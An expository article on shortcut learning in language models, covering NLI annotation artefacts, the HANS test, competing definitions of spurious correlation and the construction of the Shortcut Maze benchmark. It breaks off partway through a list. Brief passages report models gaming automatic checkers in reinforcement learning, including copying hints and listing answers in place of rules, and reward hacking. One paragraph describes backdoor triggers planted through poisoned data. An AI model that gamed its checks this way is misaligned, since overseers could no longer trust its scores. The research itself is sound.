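# Shortcut learning in large language models and the Shortcut Maze benchmark

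## Background: how a model can be right for the wrong reason

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine learning system to rely on a feature of the input that happens to accompany the right answer, and to fail when the feature no longer accompanies that answer. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a collection of beer reviews. The people who write casually mostly like their beer, while the people who write formally are professional critics and hard to please. A program trained on these reviews to separate high ratings from low ones can do well by using tone alone. But a program that relies on tone will predict a low rating for a professional critic's formally written rave.

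In this example, tone is a *cue*, a property of the input that correlates with the answer in some data but is not what the model is asked to judge. The reviewer's verdict on the beer is the *core feature*, the part of the text that should determine the rating. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a cue instead of the core feature. The link between tone and rating is a *spurious correlation*, one that holds in the data but not for the intended reason (researchers disagree about exactly which correlations count as spurious). Zhou and colleagues, whose title uses "maze" as a metaphor, deliberately planted such correlations in review datasets and measured how far language models relied on them.

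Shortcut learning is usually compared to the case of Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher, exhibited him in the early 1900s, and a commission that looked for trickery in 1904 found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions, as he describes in his book *Clever Hans*. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse was reacting to tiny unconscious movements, which *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, a much later study of pointing experiments, describes as head jerks and shifts in body orientation. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a survey by Du, He and colleagues (2022), lists "Clever Hans effect" as one of several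 names for shortcut learning in language models. Pfungst's method of keeping the sums the same and removing the cue is also still in use.

### Why an ordinary test does not catch it

A *classifier* is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The correct category for an example is its *label*, which for a beer review might be "positive" or "negative". Developers usually collect many labelled examples and split them at random into a *training set* and a *test set*. They adjust the program's weights (its internal numbers) until its outputs match the labels in the training set. They hold back the test set to check that the program has done more than memorise the training examples.

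Held-back examples catch memorisation but cannot catch a shortcut. Suppose that 90% of the casual reviews are positive and 90% of the formal ones are negative. The rule "casual means positive, formal means negative" is then right on 90% of the training set. A random split leaves roughly the same proportions in the test set, so the rule scores about 90% there too. A second program that weighs the reviewer's verdict but sometimes misreads sarcasm might also score 90%, and the two scores would not show which program used the shortcut. But in a magazine whose critics write formally and review only beers they recommend, every review is formal and positive, so the tone rule gets all of them wrong.

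Du and colleagues write the ordinary case as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the label. This means that every combination of text and label is as probable in the test data as in the training data. When the two sides differ, there is a *distribution shift*, and researchers call the new data "out-of-distribution". A shift can expose a shortcut only if it changes the link between the label and the cue the shortcut relies on. Reviews of a brewery new to the program are a shift of sorts, but the tone rule will still work on them if the casual drinkers are happy and the critics are unhappy.

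Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to carry over to more challenging conditions, such as real use. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer matched shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about what they looked like.

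At least three rules fit those training pictures. A model could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures favours shape. People expect it, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A rule is therefore a shortcut only relative to what somebody wanted the model to learn. Shortcuts also differ from overfitting, where a rule works on the training examples but already fails on new ones from the same source.

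This also happens outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

### Natural language inference and the missing premise

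Much of the early evidence for shortcut learning in language comes from one task, *natural language inference* (NLI). A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives a set of examples from SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 550,000 pairs, with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

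| Label | Hypothesis (paraphrased) |
|---|---|
| Entailment | The dock has at least three people on it. |
| Neutral | The woman sells the sticks to support her family. |
| Contradiction | The woman is not charging for the sticks. |

Paid online workers wrote the hypotheses. Each saw a premise and wrote one sentence for each label, and people who do that hundreds of times develop habits. They tend to use "nobody" or "never" for a contradiction, add a purpose or a reason for a neutral sentence, and use more general words for an entailment, such as "animal" for "dog". The instructions may have encouraged this. In the SNLI guidelines, the sample entailment for a premise about two dogs in a field was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were strong signs of entailment in the finished dataset. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns *annotation artefacts*.

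To measure how well the artefacts predict the label, they trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It could not do inference without the premises, but it still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a successor dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

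In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the datasets but not on the other four, so the problem lies in particular datasets rather than in the task. The model reached 69.0% on SNLI. On a dataset that researchers had converted automatically from another language task, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for systems that read both sentences.

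These results show that a shortcut was available, but not that full systems took it, since a system that reads both sentences might ignore the give-away words. To investigate, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The drop is consistent with reliance on artefacts, though some of the hard examples may be hard for other reasons too. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard part by construction, so the system's 72.7% there means that it was getting a good deal of information from the premise.

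The problem remains when language models write the hypotheses instead of people. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on the human-written SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own evaluation set and 88% on one with hypotheses written by GPT-4.

### HANS: a test built to make the shortcut fail

A better way to test whether a model relies on a shortcut is to write examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this for word overlap in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, "entailment" is usually a good guess. Of the MNLI training examples with this complete overlap, 2,158 were labeled entailment and 261 were not. To test whether models relied on this pattern, they used templates to generate HANS (Heuristic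 Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that all have complete overlap but of which only half are entailments.

HANS covers three versions of the guess, each narrower than the one before. The main system tested was Google's BERT, one of the strongest language models of its day, after further training on MNLI. It scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. The table shows its accuracy on HANS, where chance is 50%.

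| Rule of thumb | Example where it fails | BERT where the rule works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis made of the premise's words follows | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken stretch of the premise follows | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete clause or phrase in the premise follows | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." / "The actor slept." | 98% | 16% |

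People recruited online also found the sentences difficult, with 76% accuracy on a sample. But their errors were spread evenly, with 75% accuracy on entailments and 77% on the rest, while BERT's errors were almost all in one of these two groups. This imbalance is stronger evidence of a shortcut than BERT's low score. BERT was also capable of doing better. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data, its accuracy on each of the six parts of HANS rounded to 100%. Some of that improvement may come from memorised templates, since the model did not always handle sentence types that the researchers had kept out of the additions.

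Models that score almost the same on a standard test can learn different rules. In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI a hundred times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All hundred copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, which comes from the same source as its training set. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctors and the lawyer above, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

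Researchers still use HANS. *UNMASK* (2026), which proposes a method for discovering shortcuts, reports that an ordinarily trained BERT scores 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS word-overlap pairs where the right answer is "not entailed". BERT is tiny by present standards, but greater size alone may not fix the problem. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an earlier comparison in which the far larger GPT-3, after training on MNLI, did about as well on HANS as RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

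### Three ways a language model meets a task

All the BERT results above come from *fine-tuning*. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict words in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, they continue the training on labelled examples of one task, which changes the model's weights. The model learns shortcuts from those examples, as BERT learned the overlap rule from MNLI. Pretraining also has an influence. Du and colleagues cite a comparison in which RoBERTa, pretrained somewhat differently from BERT, beat it by around 20% in accuracy on HANS.

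Most people who use language models today don't fine-tune them. They write a *prompt*, which describes the task and may include a few solved examples. Learning the task from those examples, with no change to the weights, is called *in-context learning*. The examples can contain the spurious correlation. If the four positive reviews are all casual and the four negative ones all formal, they fit a rule about tone as well as a rule about verdicts. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* that models do exploit such cues, and that larger models were more likely to. If the prompt contains no examples, any shortcut must come from earlier training or from the wording of the request.

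In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces an answer, a checker scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on automatic checkers, and a model can exploit whatever the checker fails to examine. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up a simple case in which the model must work out a string of twelve digits, but the checker checks only the last two. Every prompt contains a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint gets the same score as solving the problem.

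Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found something similar in logic puzzles. The model reads facts about some trains and has to state a rule for which ones go east, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the answers, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound". A program that checks only whether each train gets the right label accepts both the rule and the list. If the trains are renamed, the rule still works but the list fails because it uses the old names.

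The researchers then trained two copies of the same model, changing only the checker. With the ordinary checker, a gap opened partway through training between the model's scores before and after the trains were renamed, and it kept growing. With a checker that renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the reward produced the shortcut, though only for one family of puzzles.

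Calling this a shortcut stretches the term a little, since the weakness is in the checker and not in a set of labelled examples. But Geirhos and colleagues already counted such cases as shortcuts, including a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that the same weakness explains why reasoning models guess answers to science problems and then check them. A reward for the final answer alone is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. The paper has not yet tested this conjecture with a training experiment.

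## When a cue counts as spurious

Calling a correlation spurious implies that a model should not use it. That is easy to accept for tone in beer reviews, but harder for the word "not" in an inference task, because a reader who ignores "not" will often get the answer wrong. Researchers have proposed several definitions of "spurious", and whether a case like this one counts depends on which definition is used.

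### Three definitions

The simplest definition is statistical. *UNMASK* treats a cue and a label as spuriously correlated when P(label | cue) ≠ P(label), that is, when the label is either more or less common among examples with the cue than in the data as a whole. If half of all beer reviews are positive but 90% of the casual ones are, casual tone is spuriously correlated with the positive label. Anyone with the data can check this by counting. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, report that 2,381 pairs in SNLI's training set contain the word "nobody", and that 2,368 of them are labeled "contradiction".

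But counting does not distinguish tone from a word like "delicious", which also makes a positive label more likely but which a model should use. *UNMASK* therefore screens the cues first. A language model proposes patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, and only those go on to the statistical test. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, builds the screening into its definition of a spurious correlation, which links a class with an attribute that is, by stipulation, not predictive of it. Either way, the cue is judged irrelevant before the formula is applied.

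Under the causal definition, a cue is spurious if changing it, and nothing else, would leave the right answer the same. A positive review in formal language is still positive when rewritten in slang, so tone is spurious. Replacing "delicious" with "undrinkable" changes the right answer, so "delicious" is not a spurious cue. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) turns this definition into a requirement on models. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if the cue had the value z. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to the cue if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two values z and z′.

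Veitch and colleagues describe two ways in which a cue can correlate with a label that it does not affect. One is confounding, where something else influences both. Suppose a model predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful. If book reviewers are more cheerful than clothing reviewers, and book buyers also vote reviews helpful more often, then cheerful reviews will get more votes whether or not cheerfulness makes a review more helpful. The other is selection, where the correlation comes from how the data was chosen. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, then horror will correlate with high scores in that dataset.

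*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the strictest definition. It calls a task a *competency problem* if p(y | xᵢ) is the same for every label y, where xᵢ is any single feature, such as the presence of one word. With two labels, each should have a probability of 0.5 whichever word you pick, and any departure from that is spurious. When the labels are equally common, this formula is the same as in the statistical definition, but it applies to every word without screening, so "delicious" can be a spurious cue just as "nobody" can.

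The table applies the definitions to five cues, leaving out any screening and assuming that each cue is more common with one label than with the others.

| Cue | Statistical | Causal | Competency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delicious" in a beer review | Spurious | Not spurious | Spurious |
| "Not" in an inference hypothesis | Spurious | Usually not spurious | Spurious |
| Words shared by premise and hypothesis | Spurious | Usually not spurious | Not covered, since it is not a single word |
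| Director's name in a film review | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| Identity term in an online comment | Spurious | Depends on the comment | Spurious |

### Why no single word should give the answer away

It may seem perverse to call "delicious" or "amazing" a spurious sign of a good review. The argument of Gardner and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. Understanding language means combining many pieces of meaning, each of which reveals little about the whole.
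2. Any word can occur in a context that cancels or reverses its usual contribution. "Amazing" can be negated, sarcastic or part of a metaphor.
3. A competent speaker knows this and does not judge a review by the presence of "amazing" alone.
4. So if "amazing" predicts the label in some dataset, that reflects how often people use the word in such reviews, and not how words combine to form meanings.
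5. A model can exploit that frequency without combining anything, so a dataset that is meant to test understanding should not contain it.

Whether a cue counts as spurious depends on the aim. Gardner and colleagues agree that a developer who only wants accurate ratings should let the model use the word "amazing", but they object to treating the resulting score as a measure of linguistic competence.

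They also show how easily a dataset falls short of this standard. Suppose a writer drafts examples from an unbiased source, but discards each negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and drafts another. The share of positive examples among those with "amazing" is then 1/(2 − r), which is 50% if the writer discards nothing, 67% if r is one half, and 100% if r is 1. Collecting more examples in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not bring the share back to 50%.

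To detect it, Gardner and colleagues compute z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) for each word, where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias (one third in SNLI). Suppose a word has one label 36% of the time. If it occurs 100 times, z is about 0.6, which is not unusual. If it occurs 10,000 times, z is about 5.7, which is significant even after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words. This is why common words stand out in SNLI. The two with the strongest evidence for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which fits the writers' habit of adding a purpose.

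The argument's weak point is that it considers only single words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, point out that context can also reverse the meaning of a pair of words. Suppose a training set has four reviews, where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency standard. But a model can memorise the pairs, learn that "very good" is positive, and then misread "not very good". If pairs are suspect, longer combinations are too, and a dataset that balanced every combination would leave nothing to learn. Gardner and colleagues themselves call the choice of what counts as a simple feature "somewhat arbitrary".

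### Informative words and words that matter

Eisenstein (2022) replied differently in *Informativeness and Invariance*, arguing that whether a word is informative about the label is separate from whether changing the word can change the correct label. To show this, Eisenstein uses a toy language with sentences like "the pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious". Each sentence has a food, a linking verb that may be negated, and a description, and the task is to decide whether the sentiment is positive.

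Suppose the writers like pizza and dislike sushi. Positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. A pizza sentence is then positive with probability (1 + α)/2, which is 90% when α is 0.8. So "pizza" is highly informative about sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes whether a sentence is positive.

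Now suppose that the writers use negation half the time. Half the positive sentences say that the food "is great" and half that it "isn't disappointing". Half the negative ones say that it "is disappointing" and half that it "isn't great". "Isn't" is then equally common with both labels, and so is "great", so neither word alone predicts the label. But swapping "is" with "isn't", or "great" with "disappointing", reverses the sentiment of any of these sentences.

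The second case also shows that competency problems are rare. If the writers negate a little less than half the time, as people surely do, some word becomes informative, although such settings "do not meet any reasonable definition of bias". A richer language requires more such balances, and practically no real dataset is a competency problem. Eisenstein therefore recommends concentrating on words that are informative even though changing them would not change the right label, because those correlations are the most likely to break. For example, reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who think "amazing" is an insult.

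The disagreement is partly about what the definition is for. The perfectly balanced toy language is a good model for a test that nobody can pass without combining words, and in such a test "great" has to be balanced along with everything else. But the competency definition counts far too many cues as spurious to predict which models will fail in use, and on that question Eisenstein has the stronger argument. The causal definition is awkward too, because it puts "isn't" and "great" in the same category. Both affect the sentiment, but much of the worry about spurious correlations in language began with negation words.

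### Cues that are necessary but not sufficient

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) use two probabilities to explain what is odd about negation. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label of an example with both the cue and the label would change if something else replaced the cue. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the cue to an example with neither would produce the label.

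A director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency for a sentiment label. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is positive whoever made the film, and adding "Spielberg" to a bad review does not make it positive. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient. The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and it stops doing so if another word replaces "not". But adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis often does not produce a contradiction. Word overlap is likewise often necessary for entailment but seldom sufficient. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and changing "actor" to "teacher" in the hypothesis removes the entailment, but many pairs with high overlap are not entailments.

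Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a cue as one minus its probability of sufficiency. Names and negation are both spurious on this definition, but a model should ignore the name and use the negation together with the rest of the sentence. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a type of test for each case. An invariance test changes something irrelevant and checks that the output stays the same, while a sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the answer and checks that the output reverses.

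Even this division holds only on average. The title "Titanic" is normally irrelevant to the sentiment of a review, but it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Joshi and colleagues also admit that context can change the effect of almost any word. If so, every word is spurious to some degree, which is close to what Gardner and colleagues concluded.

An experiment with MNLI shows that the division has practical consequences. Joshi and colleagues grouped examples by whether they contained a cue, made the labels equally common within each group, trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other. When the cue was "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, accuracy was much the same in both groups. When the cue was word overlap, models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap did not predict the label in their training data. High-overlap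 and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. For example, a high-overlap entailment may depend on knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", and a low-overlap one on knowing that northern Canada is cold.

RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the HANS non-entailments right, but 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailments in MNLI. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "probably". Some of the failures on HANS may therefore come from unfamiliar grammar, and not only from reliance on word overlap.

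### Identity terms and base rates

A toxicity filter classifies online comments as abusive or not. In CivilComments, a large collection of comments with toxicity labels, *UNMASK* found ten cues associated with the label, six of which contained words for identity groups. A BERT model with ordinary training classified 92.6% of comments correctly overall, but only 59.0% in the combination of identity group and label where it was least accurate.

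People do attack groups by name, so the correlation is real, but relying on it is unfair to someone who merely mentions their own religion. Veitch and colleagues note that when the cue is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same as *counterfactual fairness*, the requirement that a decision not change if only the person's group did. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend many correlations that others want to remove, but they make an exception for social biases.

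But treating identity terms as irrelevant can make a model miss toxic comments. *UNMASK* compares a model trained to discount nine of ten cues, mostly identity terms, with one trained to discount only insults. For all eight identity groups in the data, the first model did better on harmless comments and worse on toxic ones. We would expect this if identity terms were sometimes part of what makes a comment an attack. Deleting a group's name may therefore change the correct label, though replacing it with another group's name should not.

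Another difficulty is that base rates can make even a plainly non-causal cue good evidence. Imagine a film review that says only that the film turned out differently from what the writer expected. If nine in ten reviews of the director's films are positive, and vague reviews are no exception, "positive" is the best guess. A model that is invariant to the director's name cannot use that base rate. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example "Who is the president of the U.S.?" The answer depends on the year, and on whether the speaker is talking about a television series. In 2022, with no further context, the sensible answer was Joe Biden. They argue that a competent reader needs such defaults because people leave most of the context unstated, and that a dataset balanced to remove them would prevent a model from learning them.

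A base rate justifies a guess but not certainty. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three interpretation methods each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the most influential words. This single example illustrates the kind of case where Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer a model to abstain or ask.

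Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, studied how researchers decide in practice whether a correlation is spurious. Very few of the 65 papers in their first round used a formal causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it held on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it did harm. These tests can give different answers. Tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so each reliably predicts the other without causing it. Their correlation is spurious by the textbook definition in statistics, but it holds on new data.

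The same is true, within limits, of the hospital tokens in the X-ray example. A doctor may well consider how common pneumonia is at a hospital, and a model that does so will be more accurate there, though not at new hospitals. Whether the cue is spurious therefore depends on where the model will be used and what its users need from it. Veitch and colleagues call this a "problem-specific judgement", and Eisenstein likewise holds that any useful definition requires knowledge of the task.

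### Correlation in the data and reliance in the model

Whether a particular model uses a cue is a separate question from whether the cue is spurious under any of these definitions. It depends on the model's reliance on the cue, which is how much its output changes when only the cue changes.

A model does not always use a strong correlation in its training data. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are about ten times higher when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". *UNMASK* found that neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern. BERT relied on three other cues for contradiction, but RoBERTa used none of them, although it was trained on the same examples. The training data alone therefore did not determine which cues each model used.

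A model can also rely on a cue that is uncorrelated with the label, and it can be right to do so. In Eisenstein's balanced language, "isn't" does not predict the label by itself, but a model that labels every sentence correctly must change its answer when "isn't" replaces "is".

Serrano and colleagues, however, found that making the training data more balanced did not remove models' bias toward words' usual labels. They gave extra weight to training examples in which words occurred with an unusual label, adjusting for thousands of words at once. In a set of Quora question pairs, where the task is to spot duplicates, this reduced the average distance between a word's label shares and an even split from 0.154 to 0.047. Models trained on the reweighted data were still more accurate when words occurred with their usual label, by a margin far too large to be chance. Pretraining cannot be the whole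 reason, because small networks trained from scratch showed the same bias.

One likely reason is that the correlations remained in two-word phrases. In SNLI, reweighting single words roughly doubled the corresponding imbalance for phrases, from 0.059 to 0.122. So reliance on a word continued after most of the word's own correlation with the label was gone, though this is not a pure case of reliance without correlation.

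### Memorisation, adversarial examples, reward hacking and backdoors

Several other failures resemble shortcuts. For example, a model may have memorized a test question and its answer during training. Storing the label of the SNLI pair about bamboo sticks does not help it with any other pair, whereas the rule "nobody means contradiction" works on most new SNLI pairs that contain "nobody". Geirhos and colleagues, however, count rote learning as a form of shortcut learning. In their example, a student named Bob learns a history chapter by rote and does better in a multiple-choice exam than Alice, who tried to understand it, but his method would fail in a more general test.

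An *adversarial example* is an input with a tiny change, often invisible to people, that causes a model to make a mistake. A picture of a dog might look unchanged, but the model now outputs "cat". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute this to patterns that are highly predictive but brittle and meaningless to people. In one experiment, they labelled such altered pictures with the wrong class (the dog as "cat") and trained a new model on them. The new model still worked on ordinary pictures, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

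These patterns overlap only partly with shortcuts, although Du and colleagues treat vulnerability to adversarial attack as a result of shortcut learning. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates patterns that are artefacts of the dataset from patterns entangled with features that people recognise, and only the artefacts are clearly shortcuts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and use no pattern in the data, which makes them bugs in the ordinary sense.

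In *reward hacking*, a model scores well in an unintended way. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train a chatbot. *UNMASK* found that a teacherly opening was associated with the preferred answer in the mathematics part of one preference dataset. If a reward model relied on that opening, it would be using a shortcut, and a chatbot that learned from its scores to open every answer that way, right or wrong, would be reward hacking.

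Geirhos and colleagues group reward hacking with shortcuts, but one reason to separate the two is that reward hacking needs neither a cue nor a distribution shift. The program that paused Tetris to avoid losing did not rely on a correlation that later broke, because pausing always prevents losing.

A *backdoor* is a correlation that somebody plants so that a trigger will produce an output of their choice. An attacker might add an odd phrase to a few hundred spam messages and label them "not spam". A spam filter can learn this phrase in the same way as an accidental cue. But accidental cues like "nobody" cause errors in everyday text, whereas the attacker picks a phrase that ordinary messages do not contain, so the filter seems to work until the attacker uses it.

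Researchers who study shortcuts also plant cues, but they make them common. In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues put "!!" in a quarter of the MNLI examples and gave 90% of those the neutral label. A cue like this is clearly irrelevant to inference, which avoids most disputes about what counts as spurious. The drawback is that "!!" is nothing like the cues in real datasets.

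## How the Shortcut Maze benchmark is built

In the Shortcut Maze, a model reads a short text, such as a customer's review, and picks a label, such as a rating from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark by planting seven types of cue in three existing collections of text, so they know exactly what each cue is, how often it occurs and which labels it goes with. They presented the benchmark at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2024.

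### The gap in earlier tests

Zhou and colleagues argue that earlier tests mostly added particular letters, punctuation marks or words to the beginning or end of a text. They consider such cues unrealistic, easy to detect and unlikely to mislead a sophisticated model. In the main experiments of Tang and colleagues, for example, the cue was a common word, or the sentence "This is a shortcut", at the end of a review. Others used letter pairs like "cf", or a dollar sign.

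The gap was narrower than this suggests, however, because Tang and colleagues also tried the style of the Bible and of Shakespeare as cues, and one researcher, Ruixiang Tang, worked on both papers. Zhou and colleagues also cite *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks* (Liusie, Raina and colleagues, 2022) for its simple cues, but that paper deliberately used correlations already in the data instead of inserting cues. It showed that a model could predict the label significantly better than chance from "stop words" alone, which are very common words like "the" and "of".

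Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, created a correlation by leaving examples out. From a set of Amazon reviews, they kept reviews containing "book" only if they were positive and reviews containing "movie" only if they were negative. The remaining reviews were real and unaltered. But filtering works only for words that reviewers already use often, and it shrinks the dataset.

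In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied filtering to whole subjects, for example by keeping only positive reviews among those that discussed food. (The two first authors named Zhou are different people.) The Shortcut Maze paper cites this work but still lists "concept occurrence" among the types that nobody had investigated, a claim that is hard to accept. The benchmark's real contribution is to put many types of cue into the same texts, with adjustable strength, so that researchers can compare them.

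### Three classes and seven types

The benchmark divides cues into three classes. An *occurrence* cue is the presence of certain words, a *style* cue is how the text is written, and a *concept* cue is what the text discusses or its attitude to a side issue. The table shows the seven types of cue, with examples adapted from the paper. Most of the examples are versions of a positive beer review that originally read "Great balance. Awesome mouthfeel."

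| Class | Type | Goes with high labels | Goes with low labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Single term | "Honestly" | No "honestly" | "Great balance. Honestly, awesome mouthfeel." |
| Occurrence | Synonym | Any of 15 phrases meaning "honestly" | None of the phrases | "Frankly speaking, awesome mouthfeel." |
| Occurrence | Category | A country | A city | "I wrote this review in the US. Great balance." |
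| Style | Register | Formal | Casual | "The beer exhibits remarkable equilibrium on the palate" |
| Style | Author | Shakespeare | Hemingway | "A brew of wondrous balance" |
| Concept | Occurrence | A passage on aroma | A passage on appearance | "Pours a very standard gold colour. Dead flat." (a low rating) |
| Concept | Correlation | Praise for the aroma | Complaints about the aroma | "Incredible smell. Great balance." |

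Several of these types have counterparts in real data. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of the name "Spielberg" in film reviews, which is a single-term cue. Zhou and colleagues count identity terms in toxic comments as a category cue, because many different words can refer to identity groups.

The boundaries between the classes are debatable. In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) also use the example of cities paired with one sentiment and countries with the other, but they call it a concept shortcut. In their terms, a model that treats a new city like the cities it has already seen is responding to the concept of a city, not to any particular word.

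Surprisingly, the register cue in the datasets is also the reverse of the one in the beer example that opens the Shortcut Maze paper, so formal reviews have the high ratings instead of casual ones. Either direction works for testing whether a model picks up a planted link.

### The three datasets

Zhou and colleagues use two sources of text for the five types of occurrence and style cues. One is reviews from Yelp, a website where customers rate businesses, and the other is Go Emotions, a collection of short texts labelled with emotions. They use beer reviews for the two concept cues, which need texts that discuss several aspects of one thing.

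| Dataset | Labels | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, occurrence cues | Ratings 1 to 5 | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Yelp, style cues | Ratings 1 to 5 | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Go Emotions | Neutral, amusement, joy, excitement | 1,619 | 100 | 680 |
| Beer, for each aspect | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The validation sets are for choosing settings during training. The Yelp dataset is smaller for the style cues because a language model has to rewrite every review, which takes a long time. All five Yelp ratings are equally common, with 1,900 training reviews each in the larger version, so Yelp is the best dataset for calculating how much a cue helps predict the rating.

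The original Go Emotions dataset has 28 emotions. Zhou and colleagues chose four that they could rank, in the order neutral, amusement, joy and excitement, because their planting method makes a cue more common as the label's rank rises. It matters little whether joy really lies between amusement and excitement, since the method would work with the four labels in any order.

The benchmark pairs each of two datasets with five types of cue and a third dataset with two, which makes twelve combinations. Each combination comes in three strengths, so there are 36 training sets.

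### Planting "honestly", step by step

The single-term cue on Yelp is the simplest case. Zhou and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Remove the word "honestly" wherever it already occurs in the reviews.
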